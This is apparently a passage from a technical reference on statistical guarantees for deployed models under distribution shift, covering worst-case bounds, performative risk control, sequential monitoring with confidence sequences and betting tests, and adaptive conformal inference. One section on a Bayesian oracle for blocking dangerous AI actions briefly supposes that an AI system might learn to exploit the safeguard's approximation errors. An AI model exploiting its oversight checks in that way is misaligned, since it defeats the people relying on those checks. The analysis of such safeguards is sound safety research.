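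The cautious remedy is to count every unfamiliar claim as an error. If 1% of claims are unfamiliar, the upper bound on risk is 0.99 × 0.29% + 1%, or about 1.29%. If the software can recognise unfamiliar claims, sending them to people avoids this increase.

### The worst case within a stated distance

A team that can't say what kind of change to expect may still be able to assume a limit on its size. It then considers every future distribution within that distance of the past one and reports the model's highest risk under any of them. This bound depends heavily on how the team measures distance.

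Take the doubling of hard cases again. The total variation distance $d$ between the old and new traffic is 0.02. The chi-square divergence $D$, the average of $(w-1)^2$ over past cases, is 0.0204. The density ratio, meaning the largest weight of any case, is $M = 2$. For a past risk $R$, the worst cases are

$$R + d, \qquad R + \sqrt{D\,R\,(1-R)}, \qquad M R.$$

The formulas are this simple because the bound depends only on how often errors occur. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, prove a result of this kind for a family of distances that includes chi-square. Grouping cases into errors and non-errors can't increase such a distance, so the search over all possible futures reduces to a search over the error rate. For the chi-square divergence, changing the error rate from $R$ to $R'$ requires a divergence of at least $(R'-R)^2/(R(1-R))$. Setting this equal to the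 maximum allowed divergence $D$ and solving for $R'$ gives the middle formula.

All three formulas increase with $R$ at the rates shown below, so the team can substitute its 95% upper bound of 0.29% for $R$, and the results still hold with 95% confidence.

| Upper bound on past risk | Total variation 0.02 | Chi-square 0.0204 | Density ratio at most 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29% | 2.29% | 1.06% | 0.58% |
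| 2% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 30% | 32% | 36.5% | 60% |

The true risk after the doubling is 0.3%, so all three bounds hold, but the first is nearly eight times the true risk. Total variation allows the 2% of traffic that changes to consist entirely of new errors, even though that would make errors about eight times as common. The density ratio excludes this because no type of case can become more than twice as common.

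When errors are frequent, the order reverses. Doubling a 30% error rate would require a large change in the traffic, which the limit on total variation rules out. At a 2% error rate the three bounds agree, because the errors could be exactly the hard cases, and doubling those cases would double the errors. If the team can defend several of these limits, it can use whichever gives the lowest bound.

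Cauchois and colleagues use such sets of futures to make prediction sets robust. The prediction sets must cover about 93.5% of cases from the past distribution to keep 90% coverage after any shift with a chi-square divergence of 0.0204. This increase is relatively small because coverage failures are fairly common at these levels.

### Who could justify the radius?

When errors are rare, a limit on the density ratio has a practical advantage because many managers could consider whether any kind of claim might become more than twice as common, but few could defend a chi-square divergence of 0.0204. It is also the easiest limit to break, because a single claim of a kind that had no chance of occurring last year makes the ratio infinite. The same claim makes the chi-square divergence infinite, but a limit on total variation can still hold if such claims are few.

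A limit on total variation can also account for a small concept shift. In the earlier example, a new rule reversed the right answer for 0.5% of claims and raised the risk to about 0.7%. A total variation limit of 0.005 gives a bound of 0.79%, close to the actual risk. The other two distances give no bound when applied to the new claims and answers together, because those answers never occurred with those claims before.

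Cauchois and colleagues suggest choosing the radius from the log. Their procedure searches for regions of the inputs that contain at least a chosen share of the cases and where the prediction sets have poor coverage. It then widens the sets until coverage is adequate on nearly all the regions it samples. A version that needs less computation uses regression to find the direction in which the model's errors grow fastest, and protects against shifts in that direction.

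The idea is reasonable, since it makes a future made up of familiar groups in new proportions less dangerous. But it can raise the bound considerably when errors are rare. If the example team protects against a future drawn entirely from any one region with at least 2% of last year's traffic, it must allow for every case being hard, so its bound is at least 8.3%. The search also can't find a region that the log doesn't contain. Cauchois and colleagues call the method a heuristic.

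They also cite evidence that even careful attempts to reproduce past data can fail. When researchers built new test sets for two standard image-recognition benchmarks by following the original procedures, error rates rose by 50–100%. This is a reason to avoid a radius near zero, though it doesn't show that a density ratio of 2 is safe for insurance claims. An outside party such as an insurer or regulator could set a minimum radius, which would at least prevent the team from choosing whichever value makes its model look acceptable.

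### Estimating the error rate without labels

New inputs usually arrive long before their correct answers, so a team may want to estimate the current error rate from the inputs and the model's outputs. The impossibility result of Garg and colleagues, discussed earlier, means that any such method needs an assumption. Their method, average thresholded confidence, assumes that low confidence predicts the number of errors as well as it did in the past.

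The team first chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled old cases below it equals the old error rate. In the example, 20 of the 10,000 cases fall below the threshold, although they needn't be the 20 errors. The estimated new error rate is then the share of unlabelled new cases below the same threshold. If 30 of the next 10,000 fall below it, the estimate is 0.3%.

When hard cases double, the accuracy of this method depends on which cases have low confidence. If half of the 20 low-confidence cases are hard, as half the errors are, the estimate rises to the correct 0.3%. If all 20 are hard, it rises to 0.4%, and if all are routine, it falls slightly below 0.2%. So an estimate that matches the past error rate perfectly can still move in the wrong direction after a shift. With so few low-confidence cases, the estimate is also noisy.

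Rosenfeld and Garg's disagreement discrepancy produces an upper bound instead of an estimate. The team trains a second model, called a critic, to agree with the deployed model on old inputs and disagree with it as often as possible on new ones. Write $A_{\text{old}}$ and $A_{\text{new}}$ for the shares of cases on which the two models disagree. The bound, before any allowance for sampling error, is

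$$R_{\text{new}} \le R_{\text{old}} + (A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{old}}).$$

In this argument, the correct answers count as another possible critic. The deployed model's rate of disagreement with them is its error rate, so the rise in risk equals the rise in that disagreement. The bound holds if the model's disagreement with the trained critic rises at least as much. This assumes that training finds such a critic, which it may not if the correct answers follow a pattern that the critic can't represent.

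Suppose the critic disagrees on 0.1% of old cases and 0.6% of new ones. The bound is then 0.7% before sampling error. But with 10,000 old and 10,000 new cases, none of them used to train the critic, Hoeffding's inequality adds 2.7 percentage points, far more than the rise the team wants to detect. The approach suits error rates of 10% or 20% better than those of the example model.

### Change caused by the model itself

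The methods so far assume that the team's choices don't affect the future distribution. But if a lender relaxes its threshold for automatic approval, applicants may adapt to the new rule, and reweighting last year's data doesn't account for their response.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, assume a limit on how strongly people respond. Let $\lambda$ be a threshold between 0 and 1, with the system deciding fewer cases by itself as $\lambda$ rises. The sensitivity $\gamma$ is the most that the distribution of losses can move, in Wasserstein distance, per unit of change in $\lambda$. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average change in the losses that turns one distribution into the other, so the average loss can't change by more than this distance.

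The procedure starts with the safest threshold, at which people decide everything. After each round, the team collects new labelled cases and lowers the threshold to the smallest $\lambda$ that satisfies

$$\hat R(\lambda) + c + \tau\,(\lambda_{\text{old}} - \lambda) \le \alpha.$$

Here $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the loss that the new threshold would have had on the latest data, $c$ allows for sampling error, and the last term allows for people's response. The user must choose $\tau$ to be at least $\gamma$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the risk stays at or below $\alpha$ in every round. The final threshold's risk is also within a chosen margin of $\alpha$, so the threshold is not too cautious.

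Li and colleagues tested the procedure on a credit dataset that they balanced so that half the applicants had serious payment problems. In the simulation, applicants reduced their predicted risk by 0.3 whenever this was enough to get them approved, while their true outcomes stayed the same. The procedure kept the risk below its 30% limit for every sufficiently large $\tau$, and even for some values of $\tau$ below 1.38, the estimated limit on $\gamma$.

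A real lender would have trouble choosing $\tau$. Li and colleagues could measure the sensitivity because they had programmed the applicants' behaviour, but they acknowledge that it is usually unknown and suggest estimating its range from knowledge of the problem. The choice of $\tau$ matters a lot at low error rates. Suppose the example team's limit is 0.1% and sampling error takes up half of that. With $\tau = 1.38$, the threshold can fall by at most 0.0004 per round, so moving it across its full range would take more than 2,700 rounds of fresh labels, whereas with $\tau = 0.01$ it could take as few as 20.

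The guarantee covers only changes that the threshold causes. If a recession makes more borrowers default, the risk can exceed the limit even if the lender chose $\tau$ correctly. The guarantee can also fail if a fraudster discovers a loophole at one threshold, because losses could then jump by more than any modest $\gamma$ allows.

### Bounding harm across a set of theories

Another approach is to list possible accounts of how the world works, including how it might change, and rely on the most pessimistic one that remains plausible. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea to block dangerous actions by AI systems. Its bound applies to a single proposed action in its context and doesn't require the data to be independent or identically distributed.

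A theory here is a probability distribution over whole sequences of observations, so it can include trends, seasons and sudden breaks. Each theory starts with a prior weight, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as data arrive. If the true theory has prior weight $\pi^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its weight never falls below $\delta\pi^*$. This holds because the reciprocal of the true theory's weight doesn't increase on average. It starts at $1/\pi^*$, so the chance that it ever reaches $1/(\delta\pi^*)$ is at most $\delta$.

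The next step is to rank the theories by their current weight and keep those that have at least a fraction $a$ of the combined weight of themselves and all theories ranked above them. If $a$ is below $\delta\pi^*$, the true theory stays on this list at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. In that case,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \le \max_{i \,\in\, \text{list}} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory } i).$$

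Suppose the example team gives 90% prior weight to the theory that the error rate stays at 0.2%, and 10% to the theory that it jumps to 2% in January. Last year's log is equally probable under both, so the weights don't change. For the bound to hold with 95% confidence if the second theory is true, $a$ must be below 0.5%. Both theories then stay on the list, so the bound for a January decision is 2%.

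The bound is valid after the jump only because the team thought of the jump beforehand. The team could also add a theory in which every decision from January is wrong, with a prior weight of one in a million. For the bound to hold if that theory is true, $a$ would have to be below one in 20 million, and the bound would rise to 100%. The prior weights and the choice of $a$ therefore determine which changes the bound covers, as a radius does in the worst-case bounds.

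Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simulated game with ten possible actions, in which a reward above a certain limit caused an explosion. The theories were 1,024 equally weighted patterns of reward, one of which was correct, so a 95% guarantee requires $a$ to be below about 0.00005. When $a$ was close to zero, the safeguard rejected almost every action. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as averaging the probability of harm over all theories. At large values, it usually underestimated the harm of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

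The main objection is to the requirement that the true theory be on the original list. Bengio and colleagues state this requirement and name the need for a single theory that models everything correctly as an open problem. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that the requirement is circular, because checking that some theory describes the world well enough is much the same problem as establishing safety. This forum post is unsigned and unreviewed, and LessWrong automatically rejected it under its rule against text written with language models, so its source gives the argument no authority.

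It is right about changes that none of the theories includes, but it goes too far in claiming that the guarantee has no approximate version. Suppose the true error rate is a constant 0.21% and the closest theory puts it at 0.20%. Over 10,000 decisions, the probabilities that these two rates give for any event differ by at most about 9 percentage points. The closest theory, whose error rate is nearly right, therefore has at most about a 14% chance of dropping off the list, instead of 5%. However, the allowance for this difference grows with the length of the record, and it is useless if the closest theory omits the change that matters.

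The method is also hard to compute. Before each action, it has to search all plausible theories for the most pessimistic one, and nobody can list all those theories even for a modest system. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to approximate the calculations. They leave open how to correct for the networks' mistakes, including those that an AI system might learn to exploit.

### Two preprints on changing environments

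Two preprints from 2026, each by a single author, analyse particular kinds of change. One, by Poudel, studies environments that alternate between calm and crisis, and is the source of the formula for a change in the mix of two groups. Poudel also proves that if the training data contain only calm periods, some losses in a crisis are unavoidable however much data there is. Two environments can look identical in calm periods but require opposite predictions in a crisis, so no learner trained only on calm periods can do well in both.

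Poudel also derives an effective sample size that depends on how often the environment switches. In the first section's example, the error rate had a 1 in 100,000 chance of switching between 0.2% and 2% at each decision. For that example, the formula doesn't guarantee even one independent block of data until the log has about 800,000 decisions.

The result is less useful as a forecast. The main theorem applies to the next observation when the current period is calm, while the market test compared eight years of training data with the following two years. The preprint reports a perfect match between its formula and the observed changes in risk, but the two had to match because both use the same estimated shares and error rates. To forecast risk, a team would still have to predict the share of crisis periods.

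The other preprint, Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, asks how much a fixed model's risk can vary as its inputs move. Over a period of length $T$, it proves that

$$\mathrm{Var}(R_t) \le \frac{\beta^2 T}{\pi^2}\int_0^T \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert J_f(X_t)\,\dot X_t\bigr\rVert^2\,dt.$$

Here $\dot X_t$ is the speed and direction in which the inputs move, $J_f$ describes how steeply the model's score changes with each input, $\beta$ limits how strongly a change in score affects the risk, and $\pi$ is the mathematical constant. Inputs can move quickly with little effect on the risk if the score hardly changes in the direction they move.

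Besides covariate shift, the theorem assumes that the change in the model's score accounts for any change in risk. This is false for a model that gives every case the same score. Such a model has a steepness of zero, but its error rate still changes if new cases have different correct answers. The bound failed in all 400 simulated runs that violated the assumption. Adding a term for how the correct answers vary with the inputs fixed the bound, but a team needs labels or further assumptions to estimate that term.

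The bound also limits only how much the risk varies, not how high it is. Landers trained gas-recognition models on early data from a set of sensors and tested them on five later batches from a three-year record. Making the model less sensitive in every direction cut the variance of its loss between batches from 0.65 to 0.02, but its average accuracy across the five gases fell from 58% to 50%. Reducing sensitivity mainly along the direction of past drift raised accuracy to 68%, with a variance of 0.34. These results could help a team choose a model whose performance holds up over time, but the team would still need a separate bound on its error rate.

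## Monitoring for a rise in risk after deployment

A team that can't defend any assumption about how its data will change can still count errors as labels arrive and raise an alarm when the risk gets too high. Suppose the example team, with 1,000 decisions a day, considers any risk above 0.3% unacceptable. It wants an alarm soon after the risk passes this limit, but few false alarms, since each one may lead the team to take the model offline or retrain it.

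### Why an ordinary bound fails under daily checks

The team could compute an ordinary 95% lower bound on the risk every evening, using all the losses since launch, and raise an alarm when the bound exceeds 0.3%. If the true risk is exactly 0.3%, the chance of a false alarm on any one evening is at most 5%. But the observed error rate fluctuates around the true risk, and the team checks it 365 times a year. The chance of at least one false alarm is roughly a third in the first year and approaches 100% if the team keeps checking.

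Podkopaev and Ramdas showed this with simulated data. An ordinary 90% bound was wrong about 10% of the time when they checked it once, but when they recomputed it as data arrived, the chance that it had been wrong at least once quickly rose well above 10%.

One correction is to divide the permitted 5% failure probability among the checks. Since the team doesn't know how many checks there will be, the shares have to shrink over time, for example in proportion to $1/i^2$ for the $i$-th check. The hundredth check then gets only 0.0003%. This division is stricter than necessary, because consecutive checks use almost the same evidence and usually fail together.

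A confidence sequence avoids the waste. It is a series of bounds, one after each observation, that all hold together with the stated probability. For lower bounds $L_t$ on a constant risk $R$,

$$P(L_t \le R \ \text{ for every } t) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The team can check a confidence sequence as often as it likes and stop at any time without invalidating the bound. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, a confidence sequence was tighter than ordinary bounds that split the permitted error probability among the checks.

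The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1, can't go into debt, and plays a game that is fair or unfavourable to him. Writing $M_t$ for his wealth after $t$ rounds,

$$P(M_t \ge 1/\delta \ \text{ for some } t) \le \delta.$$

His chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 5%. If he plans to stop as soon as he has $20, his expected wealth can't exceed the $1 he started with. A chance above 5% would make it more than $1, because 5% of $20 is $1.

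### An alarm on the running risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas combine an ordinary bound with a confidence sequence. From labelled data collected before deployment, the team computes an upper bound $U$ on the original risk. After deployment, it updates a lower bound $L_t$ on the running risk with each new label. It raises an alarm when

$$L_t > U + \epsilon_{\text{tol}},$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the rise it is willing to tolerate. If the running risk has never exceeded the original risk by more than the tolerance, a false alarm requires at least one of the two bounds to be wrong. The team can give each bound a failure probability of 2.5%, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%.

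Uncertainty about the original risk can keep the alarm from detecting a real increase. With 20 errors in 10,000 decisions, the 97.5% upper bound on the original risk is 0.31%. If the tolerance is 0.1 percentage points, the alarm goes off only when the lower bound on the risk after deployment passes 0.41%. A lasting rise from 0.2% to 0.4% is twice the tolerance, but it will probably never set off the alarm. The method also works with a fixed limit, such as the 0.3% used here, which avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on an estimate of the original risk.

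Podkopaev and Ramdas allow the distribution of losses to change at every step, so they can't always use the betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which needs a constant expected loss. When the losses are independent but their distribution drifts, they use a version of the empirical Bernstein bound that holds for a changing average.

In one simulation, a model separated two overlapping classes and had an error rate of 12.7% when the rarer class made up 25% of cases. The tolerance was 5 points, which put the threshold for harm at 17.7%. The researchers then raised that class's share by 10 points after every 200 cases, up to 85%. The test consistently detected the harm, but the running risk is slow to reflect a change. It passed the threshold at about the 945th case, whereas the current risk passed it at the 401st.

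They also tested whether the method ignores harmless changes. With a network that reads handwritten digits and a tolerance of 10 points, they distorted the images in several ways and ran the test 50 times for each. Moving the digit within the image was the only distortion that was consistently harmful, although it looks the mildest to a person. In a second test, on photographs with three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest fog consistently reduced a prediction set's coverage by more than the tolerance of 5 points.

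An alarm based on the running risk is even slower after a long good record. Suppose the example model runs at 0.2% for a year, or 365,000 decisions, and its risk then jumps to 0.6%. The running risk reaches 0.3% only after another 122,000 decisions, or four months. If the risk jumps to 0.4% instead, reaching 0.3% takes another year. No test of the running risk should raise an alarm before it reaches 0.3%, because the model's average risk since launch is still acceptable until then.

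### Betting against the limit

Timans and colleagues test the current risk instead. Their hypothesis is that the expected loss, given everything observed so far, is at or below a limit $\alpha$ at every moment, so good results last year can't compensate for bad ones today. The team bets against this hypothesis with imaginary money. With $L_i$ for the loss on decision $i$, its wealth is

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(L_i-\alpha)\bigr).$$

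The bet $\lambda_i$ must lie between 0 and $1/\alpha$ so that wealth can't become negative, and the team must choose it before seeing the loss. If the hypothesis is true, the wealth doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, an alarm set to go off when $M_t \ge 1/\delta$ then has a probability of at most $\delta$ of ever doing so.

For the example team, $\alpha$ is 0.3% and the alarm level is 20. With a bet of about 1, each error doubles the wealth and each correct decision reduces it by 0.3%. Five errors in quick succession would set off the alarm, while five errors spread over 1,700 decisions would leave the wealth below its starting value.

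The size of the bet affects how quickly the team gets an alarm, but not the guarantee. Timans and colleagues bet more when past losses average far above the limit and vary little. They bet nothing when the average is at or below the limit.

The method doesn't require independent losses, but clustered errors can still void its false-alarm guarantee. In the first section's example, the long-run error rate was about 0.2%, but the expected loss rose to 20% just after each error. With a limit of 0.3%, this violates the hypothesis, so the guarantee doesn't apply, even though the team may consider the model acceptable.

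In the first experiment, a system had to recognise outliers among images. Ordinary inputs were photographs of objects and animals, and outliers were pictures of house numbers. The share of outliers rose in steps of 5 percentage points. The limit on wrong decisions and the permitted chance of a false alarm were both 10%. Timans and colleagues ran the test 50 times at each of about 100 detection thresholds. They compared the wealth process with a plain average of recent losses, which raised an alarm when it crossed the limit and made no allowance for noise.

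With one label per step and a window of 50 steps, the plain average took a mean of 77 steps to raise an alarm after the violation, but its false-alarm rate was above the permitted 10% at 71% of the thresholds. The wealth process took 349 steps and raised no false alarms.

The second experiment used satellite images of buildings and land from 2002 to 2017. A classifier trained on images up to 2012 returned a set of possible categories for each later image, and the set was again allowed to miss the right category at most 10% of the time. The experiment simulated one labelled image a day and used a one-year window. The wealth process took a mean of 239 days to detect a violation. The plain average took 137 days but again raised too many false alarms at some thresholds. With 50 labelled images a day, both methods took 52 days and neither raised a false alarm.

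The wealth process raised no false alarms in any of the reported settings, even though the experiments allowed a 10% chance of one. This suggests that the guarantee is conservative and that the method detects a rise in risk somewhat more slowly as a result. The guarantee applies to each threshold separately, so a team that monitors a hundred thresholds and switches to whichever looks best needs a further correction.

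### Delay and the harm done before an alarm

Suppose the risk jumps to a new value $p$ above the limit. An ideal test would know $p$, choose the best possible bet and start with a wealth of 1 at the moment of the jump. The logarithm of its wealth grows by a fixed average amount per case, and it reaches the alarm level after about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p\ln\dfrac{p}{\alpha}+(1-p)\ln\dfrac{1-p}{1-\alpha}}$$

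labelled cases. The table gives the results for a limit of 0.3% and $\delta = 5\%$. Extra errors are those beyond what the old risk of 0.2% would have produced.

| New risk | Labelled cases before the alarm | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 20,000 | 40 |
| 0.5% | 5,400 | 16 |
| 0.6% | 2,600 | 10 |
| 1% | 600 | 5 |

These figures are slightly too low because the last error usually makes the wealth overshoot the alarm level. A real test takes longer still because its designer doesn't know when the risk will jump or to what level.

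Small rises in the error rate cause more extra errors before an alarm than large ones do. At 1,000 decisions a day, the team detects a rise to 1% within a day, but a rise to 0.4% takes 20 days to detect and causes eight times as many extra errors. The team may accept this if each error does little harm. But if a single error could kill someone, even the five extra errors in the last row are too many, and monitoring can't replace evidence gathered before deployment.

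The table's figures also hold only if the team labels every decision immediately. If it labels a random tenth of them, the rise to 0.6% takes 26,000 decisions to detect and causes about 100 extra errors. If labels arrive 90 days late, the model makes another 90,000 decisions and 360 extra errors in the meantime. For this team, getting labels a week sooner would prevent more harm than any improvement to the test.

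### Forgetting a good record

Unlike the ideal test, which starts at the moment of the jump, a real test has usually been running for some time before it. If the example team keeps its bet at 1 while the risk is 0.2%, its wealth shrinks steadily. After 10,000 such decisions, the team would need about 14,000 more at a risk of 0.6% to recover its starting wealth. In a simplified setting with a single jump, Timans and colleagues find that the worst-case delay grows in proportion to the length of the safe period.

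Betting nothing while the past average is low protects the wealth, but an average over the whole record rises slowly, so a shorter window helps. In an experiment on the gradual wear of ships' gas turbines, the wealth process took 1,416 steps to detect a violation with the full history and 394 with a window of 50. The right length depends on the error rate. At a limit of 10%, a window of 50 cases contains about five errors, but at 0.3% the team would need about 1,700 cases to expect as many.

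Another remedy is to start a new test every day and raise an alarm when any of them signals a change. One of the tests will then have started close to the change, regardless of the model's earlier record. The guarantee is weaker, however, because with new tests starting forever, a false alarm will eventually occur, and the team can control only how often. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a 1971 result by Gary Lorden that the average time to a false alarm is at least $1/\delta$. With daily tests at $\delta = 5\%$, this minimum is only 20 days. To raise it to 1,000 days, the team needs $\delta = 0.1\%$ and an alarm level of 1,000, which raises the ideal delay for a jump to 0.6% from 2,600 cases to 5,900. That is still far less than the 122,000 decisions that the running risk needs after a good year.

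Timans and colleagues also mention detectors that Shubhanshu Shekhar and Aaditya Ramdas built from backward confidence sequences. Each detector computes one confidence sequence forwards from the start of the record and another backwards from today. It declares a change if no single value of the risk lies within both. It doesn't need a limit fixed in advance, but its two-sided form also reacts when the model improves.

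### Evidence of danger and evidence of safety

If the distribution never changes, the team can reverse its bets, so that it gains wealth from correct decisions, and test the hypothesis that the risk is above 0.3%. If the true risk is 0.2%, an ideal test would reject this hypothesis after about 16,000 cases. The team could then state with 95% confidence that the model's risk is at most 0.3% for as long as the distribution stays the same. Timans and colleagues point out that if the team tests many thresholds this way, its list of safe thresholds can only grow.

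If the distribution may change in unknown ways, those 16,000 cases show only that the model was safe while they were arriving. They can't show that it will remain safe, because later cases may come from a different distribution. A team can still collect lasting evidence that its model has become unsafe, because once the data have shown that the risk exceeded the limit at some moment, nothing that happens later can make this false.

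A long period without an alarm is evidence about past risk. If the risk had been 0.6% for the last 50,000 labelled cases, a well-designed test would almost certainly have raised an alarm. But it might easily have missed a rise to 0.4% two weeks ago, and it can't detect a jump that happened this morning. An alarm means that the risk was too high at some point, but if the problem was brief, it may already be over.

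### When labels are missing

Labels for some decisions, such as whether a borrower will default, arrive too late to be useful for monitoring. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace them with a second model that predicts where the first will make errors. They use old labelled data to choose a threshold above which the second model flags a case as a likely error, and then track the share of flagged cases. For plain errors, their bound comes down to

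$$\text{error rate now} \;\ge\; \text{share flagged now} - \text{share flagged but correct before},$$

where "now" refers to the average since deployment. Suppose the second model used to flag 0.5% of cases, of which one in five was an error, so 0.4% of all cases were flagged but correct. If it now flags 0.9%, the error rate is at least 0.5%, before any allowance for sampling error.

This assumes that the share of cases that are flagged but correct does not rise. If a batch of unusual but easy claims arrives and the second model flags them all, the team may get a false alarm. Even when the assumption holds, the team can miss a rise in errors. Suppose a new rule reverses the correct answers to some routine claims that the second model never flags. The assumption and the bound still hold, but the flagged share doesn't change, so no alarm goes off however many errors the model makes. Garg and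 colleagues' impossibility result leads us to expect this kind of change.

Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on about 7,300 artificial shifts in four datasets. It detected 83% of the shifts that the same test would have caught with true labels, and 11% of its alarms were false. When they instead put the predicted errors directly into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, the figures were 67% and 41%. The two sets of results aren't fully comparable, because each method defined a harmful shift differently.

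The second model explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, but that was enough because it only had to give most of the bad cases higher scores than the good ones.

A harder test used US census data. The researchers trained a model for each state on 2014 data to predict whether a person's income exceeded $50,000, then applied each model to other states and years. The method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. Some of the missed shifts may have been trivial, because any increase in error counted as harmful.

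A few true labels remove the need to trust the second model. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, have a labelling model, which could be a language model, guess the right answer to every case in a batch, and obtain true answers for a small sample. The estimated risk for the batch is

$$\hat R = \eta\,\hat R_{\text{guess}}^{\text{unlabelled}} + \hat R_{\text{true}}^{\text{labelled}} - \eta\,\hat R_{\text{guess}}^{\text{labelled}}.$$

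The first term is the error rate estimated from the guesses. The other two use the labelled sample to correct it, and $\eta$ sets how much the estimate relies on the guesses. The estimate is right on average for any $\eta$ chosen from past data, even if the guesses are very inaccurate, because their bias cancels. A confidence sequence for the running risk then works as before.

The false-alarm guarantee, which Zhang and colleagues describe as free of assumptions, assumes nothing about the labelling model. It does require fresh labels in every round for a random sample of current traffic.

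When errors are rare, the guesses must be very accurate to help much. Suppose the example model's risk is 0.3% and the guesses correctly flag 80% of its errors. If they also wrongly flag 0.06% of all cases, relying on them fully ($\eta = 1$) with plenty of unlabelled cases is as good as having about 2.5 times as many true labels. If they wrongly flag 1%, full reliance makes the estimate noisier than using the true labels alone. The best $\eta$ is then about 0.2, which reduces the variance by only about 15%. Zhang and colleagues report earlier and more accurate detection than with existing methods in tests on images, a language model and a telecommunications receiver.

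Monitoring is harder when the model changes too. In test-time adaptation, a deployed model keeps adjusting its parameters to unlabelled inputs. This can preserve its accuracy under shift, but its accuracy can also collapse to almost zero without any outward sign. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, compare the running risk of the whole sequence of adapted models with the original model's risk. They flag cases in which the current model's confidence is low, instead of training a second model to predict errors. After each adaptation, they use the old labelled data to choose a new confidence threshold.

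Their assumption is weaker than that of Amoukou and colleagues. The share of cases flagged despite a low loss may rise, as long as the rise is no larger than the share of high-loss cases the flags miss. Confidence has to rank low-loss cases above high-loss ones reasonably well, but it doesn't have to match the true probability of being right. If adaptation makes a model confidently wrong, few cases have low confidence and the team may get no alarm. The assumption still holds then, so the team can't conclude from it that the absence of an alarm means the risk is low.

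### Tests for any change

A team can test for any change in the data instead of a rise in risk. Conformal test martingales, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, test whether the data are exchangeable. The team scores how well each new case fits, for example by the negative of the model's error, and ranks that score among the scores of all cases so far. If the data are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely and the ranks are independent. The team bets that low ranks will be too common, and by Ville's inequality it can reject exchangeability once its wealth reaches $1/\delta$.

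Such a test checks the assumption behind many of the bounds in this reference, and it doesn't need a limit on risk. But it compares new cases only with earlier ones from the same stream. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a shift that raised the error rate by 13 percentage points from the first case after deployment. The test didn't detect it, because every case came from the same shifted distribution. When 100 normal cases came first, the test detected the shift in only a small fraction of the 50 runs. It consistently detected large, sudden changes, but its wealth was similar under slow harmless and slow harmful drifts. The wealth can also fall again as the new distribution becomes normal.

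Podkopaev and Ramdas were comparing these tests with their own method, and they chose the scores and the betting strategy, so a different design might have performed better. But any test of exchangeability can also raise an alarm when the error rate has fallen, or when the traffic has changed in a way that doesn't affect errors, because it isn't designed to detect only a rise in risk.

Such a test can even raise an alarm when nothing has changed. The clustered errors in the first section come from a stationary process, but a test that bets on one error following another would eventually reject exchangeability.

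## Adjusting the system as errors arrive

A monitoring test raises an alarm only once it has enough evidence. A team can instead adjust the system after every label, making it much more cautious after an error and slightly less cautious after a correct decision. If the team balances these adjustments correctly, the long-run error rate stays at or below a target however the data change. The proof doesn't use probability, so it covers drift, sudden shifts, adversaries and changes that the system itself causes.

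In return, the team gives up any guarantee about a particular decision or month. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the remaining guarantee weaker because it covers only the average over the stream of data. The system also needs a setting cautious enough to prevent errors. A conformal predictor can do this by returning every possible answer, and the example model can do it by referring every case to a person. If the company's staff can review only 5% of cases, no such setting exists and the guarantee doesn't apply.

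### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the idea for prediction sets. Ordinary conformal prediction with a nominal miss rate of 10% may miss more often once the data shift. Some other nominal rate, perhaps 4%, might then produce actual misses 10% of the time, and their method keeps searching for it. Write $\alpha$ for the target, $\alpha_t$ for the nominal miss rate in round $t$, and $\text{err}_t$ for the outcome, which is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. After each round,

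$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

With a target error rate of 10% and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.005, a miss lowers the nominal rate by 0.45 percentage points, which enlarges the next prediction set. A hit raises it by 0.05 points, so nine hits cancel one miss.

The proof first shows that $\alpha_t$ can't run away. If it falls below 0, the method returns every possible answer and can't miss, so $\alpha_t$ rises again. If it goes above 1, the method returns an empty set and must miss, so $\alpha_t$ falls. No step is larger than $\gamma$, so $\alpha_t$ always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up all $T$ updates gives

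$$\alpha_{T+1} = \alpha_1 + \gamma\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Since the left-hand side has limits, the sum must have them too. Rearranging,

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

If the nominal rate starts at 10%, the gap after 10,000 rounds is at most 0.905/50, or about 1.8 percentage points.

Most of that gap is on the safe side, where the miss rate is below the target. The nominal rate can fall only 0.105 below its starting value, so the average miss rate can exceed the target by at most 0.21 percentage points. This limits the run to 21 misses above the 10% allowance, however long it lasts. For a stretch that begins partway through, the limit is 202 extra misses, because the nominal rate may start anywhere in its range. Over 1,000 rounds, that limit allows a miss rate of 30%.

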